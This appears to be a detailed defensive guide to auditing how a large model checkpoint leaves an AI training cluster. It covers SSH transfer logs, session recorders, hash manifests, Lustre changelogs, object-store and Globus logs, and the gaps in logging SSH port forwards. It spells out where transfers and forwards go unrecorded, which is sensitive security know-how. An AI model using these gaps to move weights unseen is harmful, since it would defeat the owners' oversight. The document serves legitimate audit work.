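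An rsync transfer over SSH can still use the daemon's log. Davison (2005), in *How to do server-side logging with rsync running through a SSH tunnel?*, explains that the client has to address the server as if it were a daemon. SSH then starts a temporary daemon for that connection. Davison also notes that clients don't send paths to a daemon on the command line. In this mode, a log of exec commands would contain no paths, and the daemon's log would be the main record of what Dana copied.

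The temporary daemon normally runs under the user's account, so an owner who wants dependable log entries should force the command, use a configuration file that users can't edit, and send the entries to the system log.

### What session recorders keep

scp, SFTP and rsync don't use a pseudo-terminal (PTY), so a recorder that captures only PTY traffic stores nothing from these transfers. Boundary and Tailscale can store the transferred data itself, but this takes up a lot of disk space.

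HashiCorp lists the bytes sent in each direction among the fields of Boundary's audit events, so an auditor can notice a 140 GB download even though the player can't show it. The worker stores the whole recording on its local disk until the session ends, so Dana's copy needs a little over 140 GB of free space there. Boundary stops using a worker for recording when its free space falls below a set threshold, and a few large copies at once could use up that much space.

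Because Tailscale records only output, it should capture the data in downloads made with older versions of `scp`, but not uploads. The recording format stores text, and binary data may not survive the conversion intact, so the file may not be recoverable. The bigger concern is size, because Tailscale warns that when the recorder's disk is full, open sessions end and the recorder rejects new ones. An engineer downloading a large checkpoint with an older `scp` client could fill the disk and disconnect everyone else.

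Teleport's audit log has an "scp" event with the path, length and action. Leaving out the common fields, such as the user, Dana's copy would produce:

```json
{"event": "scp", "path": "/checkpoints/run7/model.ckpt", "len": 140000000000, "action": "read"}
```

Teleport's published list of events doesn't include one for SFTP, though the company says the list isn't comprehensive. Since `scp` now uses SFTP by default, a cluster owner can check which events appear by copying a file with a current client. For rsync, Teleport's "exec" event should contain the rsync command, including the directory.

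tlog needs a test as well. OpenSSH starts an external `sftp-server` through the user's login shell, as Debian's copy of the source shows. Where tlog is that shell, the data of an SFTP transfer may pass through it. `internal-sftp` runs inside the SSH server and avoids the problem.

A terminal recording is more useful when the login node is the client. If Dana logs in and types `scp model.ckpt dana@storage.example.org:`, the recording contains the command and the progress meter, which shows the file's name and the amount copied. The login node's SFTP log has no entry for this copy because the SFTP server is on `storage.example.org`, which may belong to someone else.

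### One checkpoint in each log

This table assumes that Dana's 140 GB download succeeds at the first attempt and that the laptop has no earlier copy.

| Tool | Log | User | Path | Direction | Byte count | Content evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | OpenSSH's default log | Yes | None | None | None | None |
| SFTP or current `scp` | SFTP server log at INFO | Yes, in the opening line | The file | "bytes read" | 140,000,000,000 | None |
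| Older `scp` | Exec command | Yes | The file, or a pattern | `-f` | None | None |
| Older `scp` | Teleport's "scp" event | Yes | The file | "read" | 140,000,000,000 | None |
| `rsync` over SSH | Exec command | Yes | The directory | `--sender` | None | None |
| `rsync` with a daemon | Daemon log | If the daemon requires a login | The file | "send" | The file's size; bytes sent if the owner adds them | A checksum, if the owner adds it |
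| Any of the three | Boundary's stored recording | Yes | In the stored requests or data | Yes | Slightly more than 140 GB | The data itself, without playback |

The SFTP server's log provides the most information for the least work. An auditor can start from the user and directory in an rsync command, but if Dana ran the same command every night for a month, the command log would contain 30 identical entries, even if one run transferred the checkpoint and the other 29 transferred almost nothing.

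### Allowing only SFTP

An owner can get the same log for every SSH transfer by refusing everything except SFTP. OpenSSH can do this for a group of users:

```
Match Group transfer
    ForceCommand internal-sftp -l INFO
    DisableForwarding yes
```

The last line matters because forcing a command doesn't turn off port forwarding. OpenSSH added a warning about this to its manual in April 2026. When someone in this group tries rsync or an older version of `scp`, the server replies that it allows only SFTP and logs "refusing non-sftp session". rsync can't parse that reply and will probably report a protocol mismatch, so support staff should expect questions about it.

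This rule doesn't suit a login node, where people need shells to submit jobs. It fits well on the separate data transfer machines that many HPC centres have, but it makes the logs uniform only if users normally move checkpoints through those machines. If users can still run rsync against the login node, the owner needs a log of exec commands there too.

Users who can't use rsync lose several useful features. rsync can resume an interrupted copy and check that the result is correct, skip unchanged files, and update a large file by sending only the differences. OpenSSH's `sftp` client can also resume, but it assumes that the partial file matches the original without checking, while `scp` starts again from the beginning. Restarting a 140 GB transfer on an unreliable connection could take a whole afternoon. Some other programs provide part of what rsync does. For example, `lftp` can mirror a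 directory over SFTP and resume partial files.

Sending only the differences between files probably saves the least on checkpoints. Training changes almost all of a model's weights, so successive checkpoints have few blocks in common and rsync has to send nearly everything. Rsync saves much more on source code and on datasets that grow a little each day. Datasets also produce the largest SFTP logs, because SFTP logging writes at least two lines per file, or at least 20 million lines for a dataset of ten million small images.

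Sites can sensibly require SFTP on the machines that can read the most valuable checkpoints, and allow rsync elsewhere with its commands logged. If a team needs rsync for checkpoints, the site can force it to run as a daemon over SSH. The daemon logs each file and can still resume interrupted transfers, but it requires more configuration and a command syntax that few users know.

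## Finding out what a transferred file contained

The SFTP log for Dana's copy gives the path `/checkpoints/run7/model.ckpt` and a count of 140,000,000,000 bytes. An auditor can't tell from these which weights Dana copied. Some training jobs overwrite the same file with each new checkpoint, and checkpoints of one model in one format are almost the same size however long the model has trained, so the byte count would fit every checkpoint from the run. People can also be wrong about which storage a path points to. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, warns that a job can silently write to a container's own filesystem when its user meant to use network storage.

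To find out what the file contained, an owner can keep the transferred data, compare hashes, or use the storage system's records to work out which version of the file Dana opened.

### Keeping a full copy

Boundary, for example, uses full capture. By HashiCorp's estimates, a recording of Dana's copy takes up about 140.3 GB, the same as seven million minutes of simple shell activity at 20 KB a minute. Fifty engineers who each spent four hours in a shell every working day would take more than two years to produce that much.

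The recording also contains a second copy of the weights. Boundary moves it to an object store, a service that holds files as whole objects and serves them over HTTP. Anyone with sufficient access to the store can read, change or delete the recording without going through Boundary. The owner should protect the store at least as well as the checkpoint directory and check who already has access, since staff who review shell sessions don't normally need permission to download model weights.

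To recover a file from the recording of an SFTP download, an auditor needs software that finds the server's replies and puts each block of data at the right position. If Dana resumed an interrupted rsync copy, the second recording contains only the missing data, about 50 GB, so the auditor also needs the first recording. If Dana encrypted the file before copying it, the recording contains only the encrypted version.

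Administrators turn on Boundary's recording separately for each target. Full capture is reasonable on a machine where people mostly type commands and upload small scripts, because auditors often want to read the scripts. On a machine that handles checkpoints, a 32-byte hash of each file is usually enough for the auditor.

### A manifest of hashes

A manifest lists files with their sizes and cryptographic hashes. If the owner makes one whenever a job saves a checkpoint, an auditor can later identify an exact copy under any name:

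1. The training job finishes writing `model.ckpt`.
2. A separate process reads the file, computes its SHA-256 hash and adds the hash to the manifest, along with the path, size, time and job number.
3. The process signs the manifest and sends it to a machine where the researchers can't change it.
4. When someone asks to send a file out of the cluster, a transfer gateway hashes the file and looks for the result in the manifest.

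A transfer gateway is a machine that all outgoing files must pass through. It can hash each file and compare the result with the hashes of known checkpoints. If a hash matches, the file is a byte-for-byte copy of that checkpoint. The gateway can log the match with the user's name without keeping the data.

OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has a manifest format that lists every file in a model by its hash, with one signature covering the whole list. This suits large checkpoints because training programs often save them as many files.

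The signature and the separate machine both matter because someone who can replace both a model and its unsigned hash can leave a pair that still matches. Dhekne (2026) makes this point in *Modelstamp*, which describes a Python library that stores a hash beside each saved model. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a model has a certain hash from the claim that a certain process produced it. Even when signed, a manifest with only hashes and paths supports only the claim about the hash. To say which training run produced the weights, the auditor also needs the job number and has to trust the process that recorded it.

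#### How long hashing takes

Dhekne measured SHA-256 checks at 307 to 312 MiB a second on files from 10 MiB to 1 GiB. At that rate, Dana's 140 GB checkpoint would take a little over seven minutes. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, timed an early version of its model-signing tool on a 14 GB model, running each setting once. The table assumes that time grows in proportion to file size.

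| Test | Measured | Estimate for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Dhekne's library | 307–312 MiB a second | 7 minutes |
| Sigstore, 48 virtual processors | 14 GB in 12.2 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Sigstore, the same machine, with 1 GB pieces in parallel | 14 GB in 2.1 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Sigstore, 2 virtual processors | 14 GB in about 2 minutes | 21 minutes |

The 21-second estimate is optimistic, because the storage would have to deliver almost 7 GB a second. The test machine had 200 GB of memory, so the 14 GB model may already have been in memory. Reading from slow storage can easily take longer than hashing. *What Broke & Why* reports writing to network storage at about 50 MB a second. If reads were equally slow, reading the checkpoint alone would take 47 minutes.

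The same book reports that saving a checkpoint split across GPUs paused training for about 770 seconds. Hashing during that pause would lengthen it, so a separate process should do the hashing. Hashing on the gateway may add no time, because even the 307 MiB a second that Dhekne measured is faster than a 1 Gbit/s connection, and the gateway could hash the file while sending it. But if the gateway has to approve the file before any of it leaves, the user must wait for the hash.

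An owner should record how the tool calculates its hashes. A hash built from 1 GB pieces differs from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file, so two tools can produce different hashes even when both work correctly.

#### What a hash can't identify

If one bit of a file changes, the new hash looks unrelated to the old one, and nothing in it shows that the files were nearly the same. A missing match therefore means only that the file isn't an exact copy of anything in the manifest. Engineers change files for ordinary reasons all the time, for example by compressing a checkpoint for a slow connection or converting it for another program:

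| What happened to the checkpoint | Does its hash still match? | What could identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone renamed or moved it | Yes | The manifest |
| Someone compressed it | No | Decompressing the file and hashing the result |
| Someone encrypted it | No | Decrypting the file, if the owner has the key |
| Someone split it into parts | No | Joining the parts, or hashes of pieces with the same boundaries |
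| Someone changed the file format but kept the same numbers | No | A hash of each layer |
| Someone stored the weights at lower precision | No | Comparing the weights themselves |

Most of these remedies require the transferred file, so they work at a gateway or with full capture, but not with an SFTP log alone.

*Sentry* (2025) hashes a model after a program has loaded it into a GPU's memory, and can produce a hash for each layer as well as one for the whole model. Changing only the file format should leave the layer hashes unchanged, provided the program loads the layers with the same names and number types. On models of up to 8.6 GB, Sentry's fastest method was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU. The gain was smaller for SHA-256 than for the other hash functions because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Lowering the precision defeats layer hashing too, because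 converting 16-bit weights to 8 bits changes the stored value of nearly every weight.

The best way to handle routine conversions is to add the converted files to the manifest. If the team's export tool records there that it made `model-8bit.ckpt` from run 7, the gateway can identify that file too. The owner can then set the gateway to hold any large file it can't identify until someone has looked at it.

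#### Using the manifest without a gateway

Dana's copy didn't pass through a gateway, so nobody hashed the bytes that left. The manifest is still useful if the auditor can show that the file didn't change between being hashed and being copied. Suppose the manifest has a hash for `model.ckpt` from 9 a.m., Dana copied the file at 4 p.m., and the storage system's log contains no write, truncation or rename affecting that path in between. In that case, Dana's SFTP session read from the checkpoint listed in the manifest. The auditor can also hash the file now on disk, but a match is less convincing without the storage log, because someone could have replaced the file and later restored the original.

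### Lustre changelogs

Lustre stores file names and permissions on metadata servers and file contents on other servers. The metadata servers can write a changelog, a list of events such as creating, renaming or deleting a file. According to Lustre's manual, an administrator starts the changelog by registering a program to read it.

The default changelog doesn't include opening a file to read it. Administrators have to add OPEN events and, if they want to know about failed attempts, denied opens. For Dana's copy, the main fields of the record would look like this:

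```
10OPEN 16:05:12 2026.12.01 t=[0x200000401:0x2:0x0] u=1042:1042 nid=10.20.1.5@tcp m=r--
```

The record has Dana's numeric user and group IDs, the address of the machine that opened the file, and the mode it was opened in, which is read-only here. The address belongs to the login node rather than Dana's laptop, because the SFTP server on the login node opened the file. If a container runs as root, the user ID will normally be root's.

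The `t=` field is Lustre's internal identifier for the file. OPEN records don't include the file's name, but the file's creation record has both the name and the identifier, so creation records are worth keeping for as long as the checkpoints exist. Lustre deletes records once every registered program has finished with them, so the owner needs to copy them elsewhere.

To keep the log small, Lustre writes only one OPEN record per user and open mode while that user has the file open. A job with thousands of processes reading one checkpoint therefore adds a single record. But if Dana's evaluation job has the checkpoint open all afternoon, Dana's SFTP copy at 4 p.m. may not add a record. Administrators can also exempt groups of machines from logging, such as backup servers, whose constant reading would flood the log. An auditor should check that the machines people use for transfers are not exempt.

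#### How much was read

An OPEN record doesn't show how much of the file Dana read. Lustre's jobstats feature, which is off by default, can help by counting the bytes that each job reads and writes. The machine running each process adds a job identifier, normally taken from Slurm's environment variable, to the process's requests, and the storage servers keep totals for each identifier. Unlike Slurm's own traffic counters, jobstats can separate two jobs on the same node.

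On login nodes, where there is no Slurm job, administrators can have Lustre identify activity by program name and user ID instead. Dana's copy would then appear as about 140 GB read by `sftp-server.1042`. The totals don't include file names or data that a machine already had in memory. By default, Lustre drops a job's totals after ten minutes without activity, so the owner has to collect them regularly.

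#### What the logging costs

In *Lustre Audit with Changelogs*, Buisson (2017) tested the audit features while developers were still adding them to Lustre. Reading 10,000 files added 20,000 records, one for each open and close, and Buisson advised allowing 125 bytes per record. Reading a checkpoint stored as one file therefore adds about 250 bytes of records. A training job that opens and closes each of ten million small images separately adds about 2.5 GB on every pass through the dataset.

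Logging can also slow the filesystem down. In a test where 32 client machines kept a metadata server fully busy, the changelog became the bottleneck, and Buisson suggested putting it on a separate device or in memory. The hardware and software in that test are now old, so an owner should repeat it before logging file opens on a busy filesystem. Administrators choose which event types to log separately for each metadata target (the storage behind a metadata server). Keeping checkpoints and datasets on different targets would let the owner log every time someone opens a checkpoint without logging every time a job opens an image in a dataset.

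The program that reads the changelog has to keep up as well. Pan, Chard and colleagues (2026), in *Icicle*, built a system that uses changelogs to maintain a searchable index of files. They tested it on a small Lustre cluster in Amazon's cloud with backlogs of events:

| Workload | Metadata targets | Records processed per second |
|---|---|---|
| Creating, changing and deleting files | 1 | 32,000–41,000 |
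| 32 threads opening, reading and closing files at random | 1 | About 5,400 |
| The same reading workload | 4 | More than 23,000 |

At 5,400 records a second, the 20 million records from one pass through the image dataset would take about an hour to process. These figures measure the speed of the program that reads the records, not any delay for users. An older method that looked up a path for every record processed 391 to 565 a second on the create-and-delete workloads, because each lookup took about 10 milliseconds.

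Icicle can discard OPEN events early and drop files that someone created and soon deleted, and the fastest results in the table come from doing both. This makes sense for an index of what is on the disk now, since opening a file to read it doesn't change its contents. An auditor needs the discarded events, so an owner who runs such an index should store the raw changelog separately.

Other filesystems have similar logs. IBM's *File audit logging events' descriptions*, for Spectrum Scale, lists an OPEN event that covers reading, writing and creating files. WEKA's *Audit and forwarding management* describes a log that records the first time a program opens a file, and later opens only if the access changes type or moves to another process. Counting these events won't reliably show how many times someone copied a checkpoint.

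### Access logs of object stores

Many AI teams keep checkpoints in an object store such as Amazon S3. Each download or upload is a request to the store, so the store can log it whether it came from a person's laptop, a batch job or a web portal.

The owner usually has to turn on logging for individual objects. According to AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*, CloudTrail, Amazon's audit service, doesn't log reads and writes of individual objects, which it calls "data events", by default. S3 also has separate server access logs. According to AWS, data events cost extra, but the owner can verify that nobody has altered the log files. Server access logs include the object's size and failed logins, but can't be verified this way. AWS's *How do I see who accessed my Amazon S3 buckets and objects?* adds that Amazon delivers server access logs on a best-effort basis,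 so a missing line doesn't prove that nobody downloaded the checkpoint. CloudTrail is the better choice for evidence, and the access logs are a useful supplement for object sizes.

Both logs identify the account, role or key behind the request. A team's batch jobs often share one role, and the log then shows that the role read the checkpoint but not which engineer's job used it. Giving each job its own credentials would solve this, and making them short-lived would reduce the damage if they leaked.

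Large files leave many log entries. A client that downloads a 140 GB object in 8 MB pieces makes 17,500 requests, and an auditor has to add them up to see that the client fetched the whole checkpoint. Large uploads also arrive in parts and are logged under different operation names from ordinary uploads, so a search for "PutObject" alone would miss them.

CoreWeave, which rents out AI clusters, describes a similar log for its object storage in *Audit logging*. Customers have to enable the log, and its availability is still limited. An owner who rents a cluster should ask about the log before moving checkpoints there.

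### Transfers managed by Globus

Many research centres use Globus to move large files between data transfer nodes, which are machines set aside for this work. A user asks the Globus service to copy a file from one site to another, and the service starts and supervises the copy. The user can close their laptop while the transfer runs, so a terminal recording would contain very little of it.

*Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities* (2025) describes how Globus checks a copy's integrity along the whole path from the source's storage to the destination's. Globus's *Transfer API* can list each file in a completed transfer with its source and destination paths, its size and, if Globus verified the copy, its checksum and the algorithm used. An auditor can compare that checksum with the one in the manifest, which isn't possible with scp or SFTP logs. The comparison works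 only if both checksums use the same algorithm. The examples in Globus's documentation use SHA-1, so those checksums couldn't be compared with a manifest that has only SHA-256 hashes.

A transfer request can also include the source file's expected checksum and the checksum algorithm. If the team's release tool takes the checksum from the manifest, Globus can check that it is sending the right file. Globus keeps the list of transferred files for only one month, so the owner should export it on a schedule.

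#### The local audit log

Sites with Globus's High Assurance subscription can also keep an audit log on their own data transfer nodes. Globus describes records with these details for a download:

- the person's Globus identity, the local account and the number of the transfer task
- the path that the user requested and the actual path on the storage system, if they differ
- the address that the data went to, the number of bytes and whether the transfer succeeded

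Unlike OpenSSH's SFTP log, the Globus log gives the real path even when the user requested a symbolic link. The client address in the login record belongs to the Globus service, not the user's laptop. The documented fields don't include a checksum, so the auditor has to use the task number to find the checksum in the exported list.

A site can choose High Assurance in Globus only when it creates a storage gateway, the component that connects Globus to a filesystem. An owner who wants the audit log on an existing gateway has to create a new gateway. The owner can also allow transfers only to other High Assurance sites, which leaves fewer places where a checkpoint could end up.

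| Record | Are reads logged? | Identity | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lustre changelog | Only if the owner adds OPEN events | Numeric user and group IDs, and the machine's address | About 250 bytes per file read; a bottleneck in Buisson's test with 32 clients |
| S3 logs | Only if the owner turns on data events or access logs | The account, role or key | A fee for data events; thousands of entries per checkpoint |
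| Globus audit log | Yes, with High Assurance | The Globus identity and the local account | A subscription; two records per file, plus one per login |

### A job that uploads the checkpoint itself

Suppose `run.py` in job 48213 loads the checkpoint at 2 a.m., computes the test scores, and then uploads a copy of the checkpoint to an object store through a Python library. The upload doesn't use SSH, so logs of scp, SFTP and rsync transfers won't include it. The upload may be legitimate if the team keeps finished models in that store.

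If the checkpoint is on Lustre, the job still has to open it there. If OPEN events are enabled, the changelog records the open with the engineer's user ID and the compute node's address. If jobstats is enabled, Lustre also counts about 140 GB of reads for job 48213. If the destination is the owner's own S3 bucket and data events are enabled, CloudTrail logs the upload, and the auditor can hash the uploaded object and compare the hash with the manifest.

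If the bucket belongs to someone else, the file's owner has only the records of the read. An evaluation that read the file without uploading anything would leave the same records, so the auditor would need flow records to see whether about as much data left the cluster as was read.

An alert on large outgoing transfers should catch many such uploads. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) argues that thefts that move a lot of data quickly are easier to detect than slow leaks. But that paper and *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) study weights hidden in a model's responses, so their results don't show how well an alert on file transfers would work.

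Owners can make these uploads easier to check by blocking direct internet access from compute nodes and giving jobs one approved bucket for results. A gateway can then hash files from that bucket before they leave, and researchers can still save results at any hour without waiting for approval.

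## SSH port forwarding

Port forwarding is harder to audit than a file transfer because it starts with a request for a network connection, which can carry any kind of data. A file transfer starts with a request for a command or a file service, so an auditor can at least tell that files may have moved.

Engineers on AI clusters forward ports every day, mostly to use web tools that run on compute nodes. Suppose Dana's batch job runs a notebook server, a program that lets people write and run code in a browser, on port 8888 of the compute node `gpu07`. The laptop can reach the login node but not `gpu07`, so Dana types this on the laptop and opens `http://localhost:8888` in a browser:

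```
ssh -L 8888:gpu07:8888 login01
```

1. The SSH client on the laptop listens on port 8888.
2. When the browser connects, the client asks the server for a "direct-tcpip" channel to `gpu07`, port 8888.
3. The login node looks up the name `gpu07` and opens a TCP connection to it.
4. The server confirms the channel, then copies bytes between the channel and the new connection until one side closes.

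According to the SSH manual, the server's onward connection is ordinary TCP, without SSH's encryption. If the notebook uses plain HTTP, its access token crosses the cluster's network unencrypted.

### Local, remote and dynamic forwarding

Dana's command sets up a local forward. Users can reach a training dashboard such as TensorBoard the same way, on another port. Many people also use a local forward without noticing when they run `ssh -J login01 gpu07`, which opens a direct-tcpip channel through the login node to port 22 of `gpu07` and runs a second SSH connection inside it.

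A remote forward goes in the opposite direction. If a program on the login node needs a licence server that only the office network can reach, Dana can type `ssh -R 27000:licence.example.org:27000 login01`. The SSH server on the login node then listens on port 27000 and passes each connection back to the laptop. By default, OpenSSH listens only on the node's loopback address, which other machines can't reach but everyone logged in to the node can. Traffic through Dana's forward may therefore come from somebody else.

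For a dynamic forward (`ssh -D`), the client runs a proxy on the laptop. The browser gives the proxy a host and port for each connection, which is convenient for viewing a cluster's internal status pages.

| Kind | Who listens | Channel | Who names the destination | Which machine connects to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | The user's machine | direct-tcpip | The user, in the command; the client sends it to the server | The login node |
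| Remote | The login node | forwarded-tcpip | The user, in the command; the client keeps it | The user's machine |
| Dynamic | The user's machine | direct-tcpip, one for each connection | The browser or other program; the client sends it to the server | The login node |

On the server, a dynamic forward looks like a series of local forwards. *TCP/IP Port Forwarding*, a guide from the Java SSH library Apache MINA, notes that the server resolves the destination's name in a local forward. A target logged as "localhost" is therefore the login node, not the laptop.

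### What the terminal recording holds

The server copies forwarded data between the SSH connection and a network socket. The data never passes through a pseudo-terminal (PTY), so a terminal recorder doesn't capture it. If Dana also opened a shell, the recording contains only the shell activity. A connection used only for forwarding produces no recording. OpenSSH's client gives such connections the session type "none", and version 10.0 added a way to apply separate client settings to them (OpenSSH, 2025).

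Dana could load checkpoints and run code on eight GPUs all day in the notebook, and none of it would appear in the recording. Slurm's records would show the job that started the notebook server, but not the code Dana ran in it. With `ssh -J`, Dana gets an ordinary shell on `gpu07`, but a recorder on the login node handles only the outer SSH connection and can't read the shell session encrypted inside it. An owner who allows `ssh -J` also needs a recorder on the compute nodes.

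A port forward can outlast the session recording, because OpenSSH's client stays connected after the user leaves the shell if forwarded connections are still open. The "Disconnected" line in the server's log is a better guide to when data could last have passed through the forward.

A terminal recording helps when the login node is the SSH client. If Dana types `ssh -L` or `ssh -R` in a recorded shell there, the recording contains the whole command, including the destination.

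### What OpenSSH logs

OpenSSH's server logs at the INFO level by default. NetBSD's *serverloop.c*, a copy of the server's source code from mid-2024, shows that it logs a local forward at that level only if it refuses the request. An allowed forward produces a message only at the first debug level:

```
debug1: server_request_direct_tcpip: originator 127.0.0.1 port 53122, target gpu07 port 8888
```

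The server writes this line before it checks permissions or tries to connect, so the line shows only that the client requested a connection. The originator is the address the client reports, normally the laptop's own loopback address, so it doesn't help identify anyone.

| What happened | At INFO, the default | Added at DEBUG |
|---|---|---|
| The server allowed a local or dynamic forward | Nothing | The originator and the target |
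| The server allowed it, but the target didn't answer | An error with the target | The originator |
| The server refused it because forwarding is off | The originator and the target | Nothing important |
| The server refused it because the target isn't on the permitted list | The target | The originator |
| The server allowed a remote forward | Nothing | The listening address and port |
| The server refused it because forwarding is off | Nothing; the server sends a debug message to the client | The requested address and port |

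At its default level, the log therefore records the destinations that users failed to reach but not those they reached. VERBOSE, the level between INFO and DEBUG, adds nothing about allowed forwards.

No server log level records the final destination of a remote forward. In *-R port forwarding and remote host:port info*, Blaine (2009) ran the server with full debugging and set up a remote forward to a machine called `faron`, but the output contained only the listening port. The protocol causes this, although Blaine thought it was a bug. According to Ylonen and Lonvick, a "tcpip-forward" request contains the address and port where the server should listen but not the destination, so only the client's machine has that information.

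#### Requests for a better log

Administrators have asked for a log of forwards for 25 years. In *Add Port forwarding logging inside sshd*, the Fedora user julien.t43+bugzillaredhat (2016) wrote that debug logging contained the details but wasn't manageable in production. The user linked to patches and requests sent to OpenSSH's developers in 2001, 2013 and 2015, none of which had received feedback. Fedora's maintainer thought the feature reasonable but didn't want to maintain a patch that OpenSSH had not accepted. Fedora closed the request in 2017, when that version of Fedora reached end of life.

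Lefevere (2017), in *log port forwarding*, ran a bastion, a machine that joins two otherwise separate networks, and wanted to connect each tunnel to a login. If a firewall behind the bastion logged an attack, the log would contain the bastion's address instead of the attacker's. The server's own variables gave the tunnel's origin as 0.0.0.0:0, so Lefevere wrote a second patch to correct that. Kolesnik (2021), in *feature request*, asked for a separate audit level because the forwarding line appeared at the debug1 log level, among many messages that an auditor doesn't need.

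Recent releases don't seem to have changed this. In version 10.1, OpenSSH (2025) added a handler that logs active channels and sessions when the server process receives a SIGINFO signal. The log is a snapshot, so it misses any forward that opens and closes between two signals. SIGINFO is a BSD signal that Linux doesn't define on x86 processors, so administrators would need to check whether the handler works on their cluster's build.

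The release notes for OpenSSH 10.4 and 10.5 list no new logging of forwards. OpenNET's Russian-language summary of version 10.6, from October 2026, *Выпуск OpenSSH 10.6 с устранением уязвимостей* (2026), lists an option to send keepalive messages on forwarded connections but nothing about logging them. The notes for the newest portable release, 10.6p2 of 5 November, list no such logging either (Hansteen, 2026, *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released*). An administrator can check a particular build by opening a forward to a test machine and searching the log for that machine's name.

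#### Getting the line without full debugging

Running a busy login node at DEBUG would bury the forwarding lines, and OpenSSH's manual advises against it because it violates users' privacy. A setting called LogVerbose, which OpenSSH added three months before Kolesnik's request, comes close to the audit level that Kolesnik wanted. It turns on detailed messages for chosen functions in the source code:

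```
LogVerbose serverloop.c:server_request_direct_tcpip():*
```

With this line, the server should log the target of every local and dynamic forward without turning on its other debug messages. A second pattern for `server_input_global_request()` would cover remote forwards. The setting is meant for debugging, and a later OpenSSH release could rename the functions, so the configuration needs testing after every upgrade. The system log must also keep debug-priority messages, which many systems discard.

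Linux can provide the same information from outside the SSH server. According to OpenSSH (2026), the process that handles a connection after login runs with the user's own privileges on most platforms. If auditd logs the connections this process makes, each record includes Dana's user ID, the destination's address and the time. OpenSSH doesn't wait for a connection to complete, so auditd marks the call as unsuccessful even when the connection later succeeds. A rule that keeps only successful calls would miss these forwards.

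#### A CentOS patch and a commercial server

CentOS has a patch for OpenSSH in the package from its Hyperscale group, which maintains software for very large fleets of servers. It logs each remote forward that passes the permission check, at the ordinary level. Dana's licence-server forward would produce:

```
Remote forward request succeeded: listen=localhost:27000 connect=10.20.0.14:51544 uid=1042
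```

An auditor could easily misread this line because the "connect" field holds the address of Dana's laptop, not the forward's destination, which the server never received. The patch doesn't log local or dynamic forwards, so it would still record nothing about Dana's notebook.

Tectia, a commercial server from the company SSH, logs both local and remote forwarding at its informational level. For remote forwarding, the *Port Forwarding* page of SSH's manual lists a message for the request, with the user's name and host, and further messages for each port the server opens and each connection to a forwarded port. But for an allowed local forward, the documented message has only the originator and a port number. The destination host appears only when Tectia denies a request. An owner considering Tectia for its forwarding log should therefore test whether it records the most important detail,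 where the connection went.

### What a destination can't show

Campbell counted the channels in each session during November 2010, using records from NERSC's instrumented server. Some users had more than 50 channels open at once. Most of this was web browsing, perhaps to visit social networks that the users' own institutions blocked. A high channel count is weak evidence of anything serious, because a single web page can open many connections, while someone uploading a checkpoint might need only one channel.

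Even a complete list of destinations doesn't show what data passed through the forwarded connections. Suppose the log shows that Dana's client requested a connection to `storage.example.org`, port 443. The log line would be the same whether Dana read a page of documentation there or uploaded a 140 GB checkpoint. Port 443 is normally used for HTTPS, but the SSH server doesn't check which protocol the two ends use. It also doesn't log a byte count for the channel. Flow records can supply one for the connection between the login node and the destination.

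Boundary stores the forwarded data, but an auditor can read it only if the program using the tunnel didn't encrypt it. With some work, the auditor could read a notebook session sent over plain HTTP. A 140 GB HTTPS upload would be stored as ciphertext, from which the auditor could learn only the size and timing.

For web tools, the application is usually a better source of audit records than the SSH server. A notebook server, or a web proxy in front of it, can log the user and page for each request. If the notebook saves the code people run, an auditor gets a far more useful record than a list of ports.

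### Restricting forwards

An owner can also reduce what needs logging by allowing fewer forwards. OpenSSH allows TCP forwarding by default and has four main settings for limiting it:

| Setting | What it limits | What it doesn't limit |
|---|---|---|
| `AllowTcpForwarding` | All TCP forwards, or only local or only remote ones | Forwards to Unix sockets, X11 and agent forwarding, network tunnels |
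| `PermitOpen` | The destinations of local and dynamic forwards | Remote forwards |
| `PermitListen` | The ports that remote forwards may open on the server | The destinations behind them |
| `DisableForwarding` | Every kind of forwarding | Nothing, according to the manual |

Unix sockets are files through which programs on one machine exchange data. Some development tools listen on a Unix socket instead of a port, and the SSH server controls forwarding to these sockets with a separate setting, `AllowStreamLocalForwarding`.

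`DisableForwarding` has not always worked as the manual says, though it seems the simplest choice for an account that needs no forwards. Before OpenSSH 10.0 (April 2025), it didn't turn off X11 or agent forwarding. OpenSSH disclosed that before version 10.4 (July 2026), the option also didn't override a setting that permitted network tunnels. These tunnels carry whole network packets instead of single TCP connections, so they could give a user much wider access than a forwarded port. Neither fault affected TCP forwarding, and tunnels are off by default. The `restrict` keyword, which limits what one SSH key may do, had similar trouble with tunnels and needed fixes in both 10.5 and 10.6. It makes sense to also turn off each kind of forwarding by name and test each one.

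Users with shell access can still relay connections through other software when SSH forwarding is disabled, so a cluster owner who wants to control where those connections go should also use firewall rules to limit what the login node can reach.

#### Allowing only the dashboards

This configuration lets researchers reach a notebook service and a training dashboard on a machine called `dash01`, and nothing else:

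```
Match Group researchers
    AllowTcpForwarding yes
    PermitOpen dash01:8888 dash01:6006
    PermitListen none
    AllowStreamLocalForwarding no
    AllowAgentForwarding no
    X11Forwarding no
    PermitTunnel no
```

The example uses `dash01` rather than a compute node because notebook jobs start on whichever compute node is free. `PermitOpen` compares names as text, so `gpu*:8888` doesn't match `gpu07`, and an entry for `gpu07` doesn't match its IP address. Android's copy of the source has wildcards for any host and any port, but `*:8888` would allow port 8888 on every machine the login node can reach, including machines outside the cluster. A web proxy on `dash01` that passes each user to the right job avoids this problem and can keep its own log of requests.

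`AllowTcpForwarding local` and `PermitListen none` both block remote forwards, but the server records each refusal in its own log only with `PermitListen none`.

Suppose Dana uses the notebook through this server, then tries a forward to `storage.example.org` and a remote forward on port 27000. The log would contain roughly these lines, though the wording varies between versions:

```
sshd-session[41200]: Accepted publickey for dana from 10.20.0.14 port 51544 ssh2: ED25519 SHA256:...
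sshd-session[41207]: Received request to connect to host storage.example.org port 443, but the request was denied.
sshd-session[41207]: Received request from 10.20.0.14 port 51544 to remote forward to host localhost port 27000, but the request was denied.
sshd-session[41207]: Disconnected from user dana 10.20.0.14 port 51544
```

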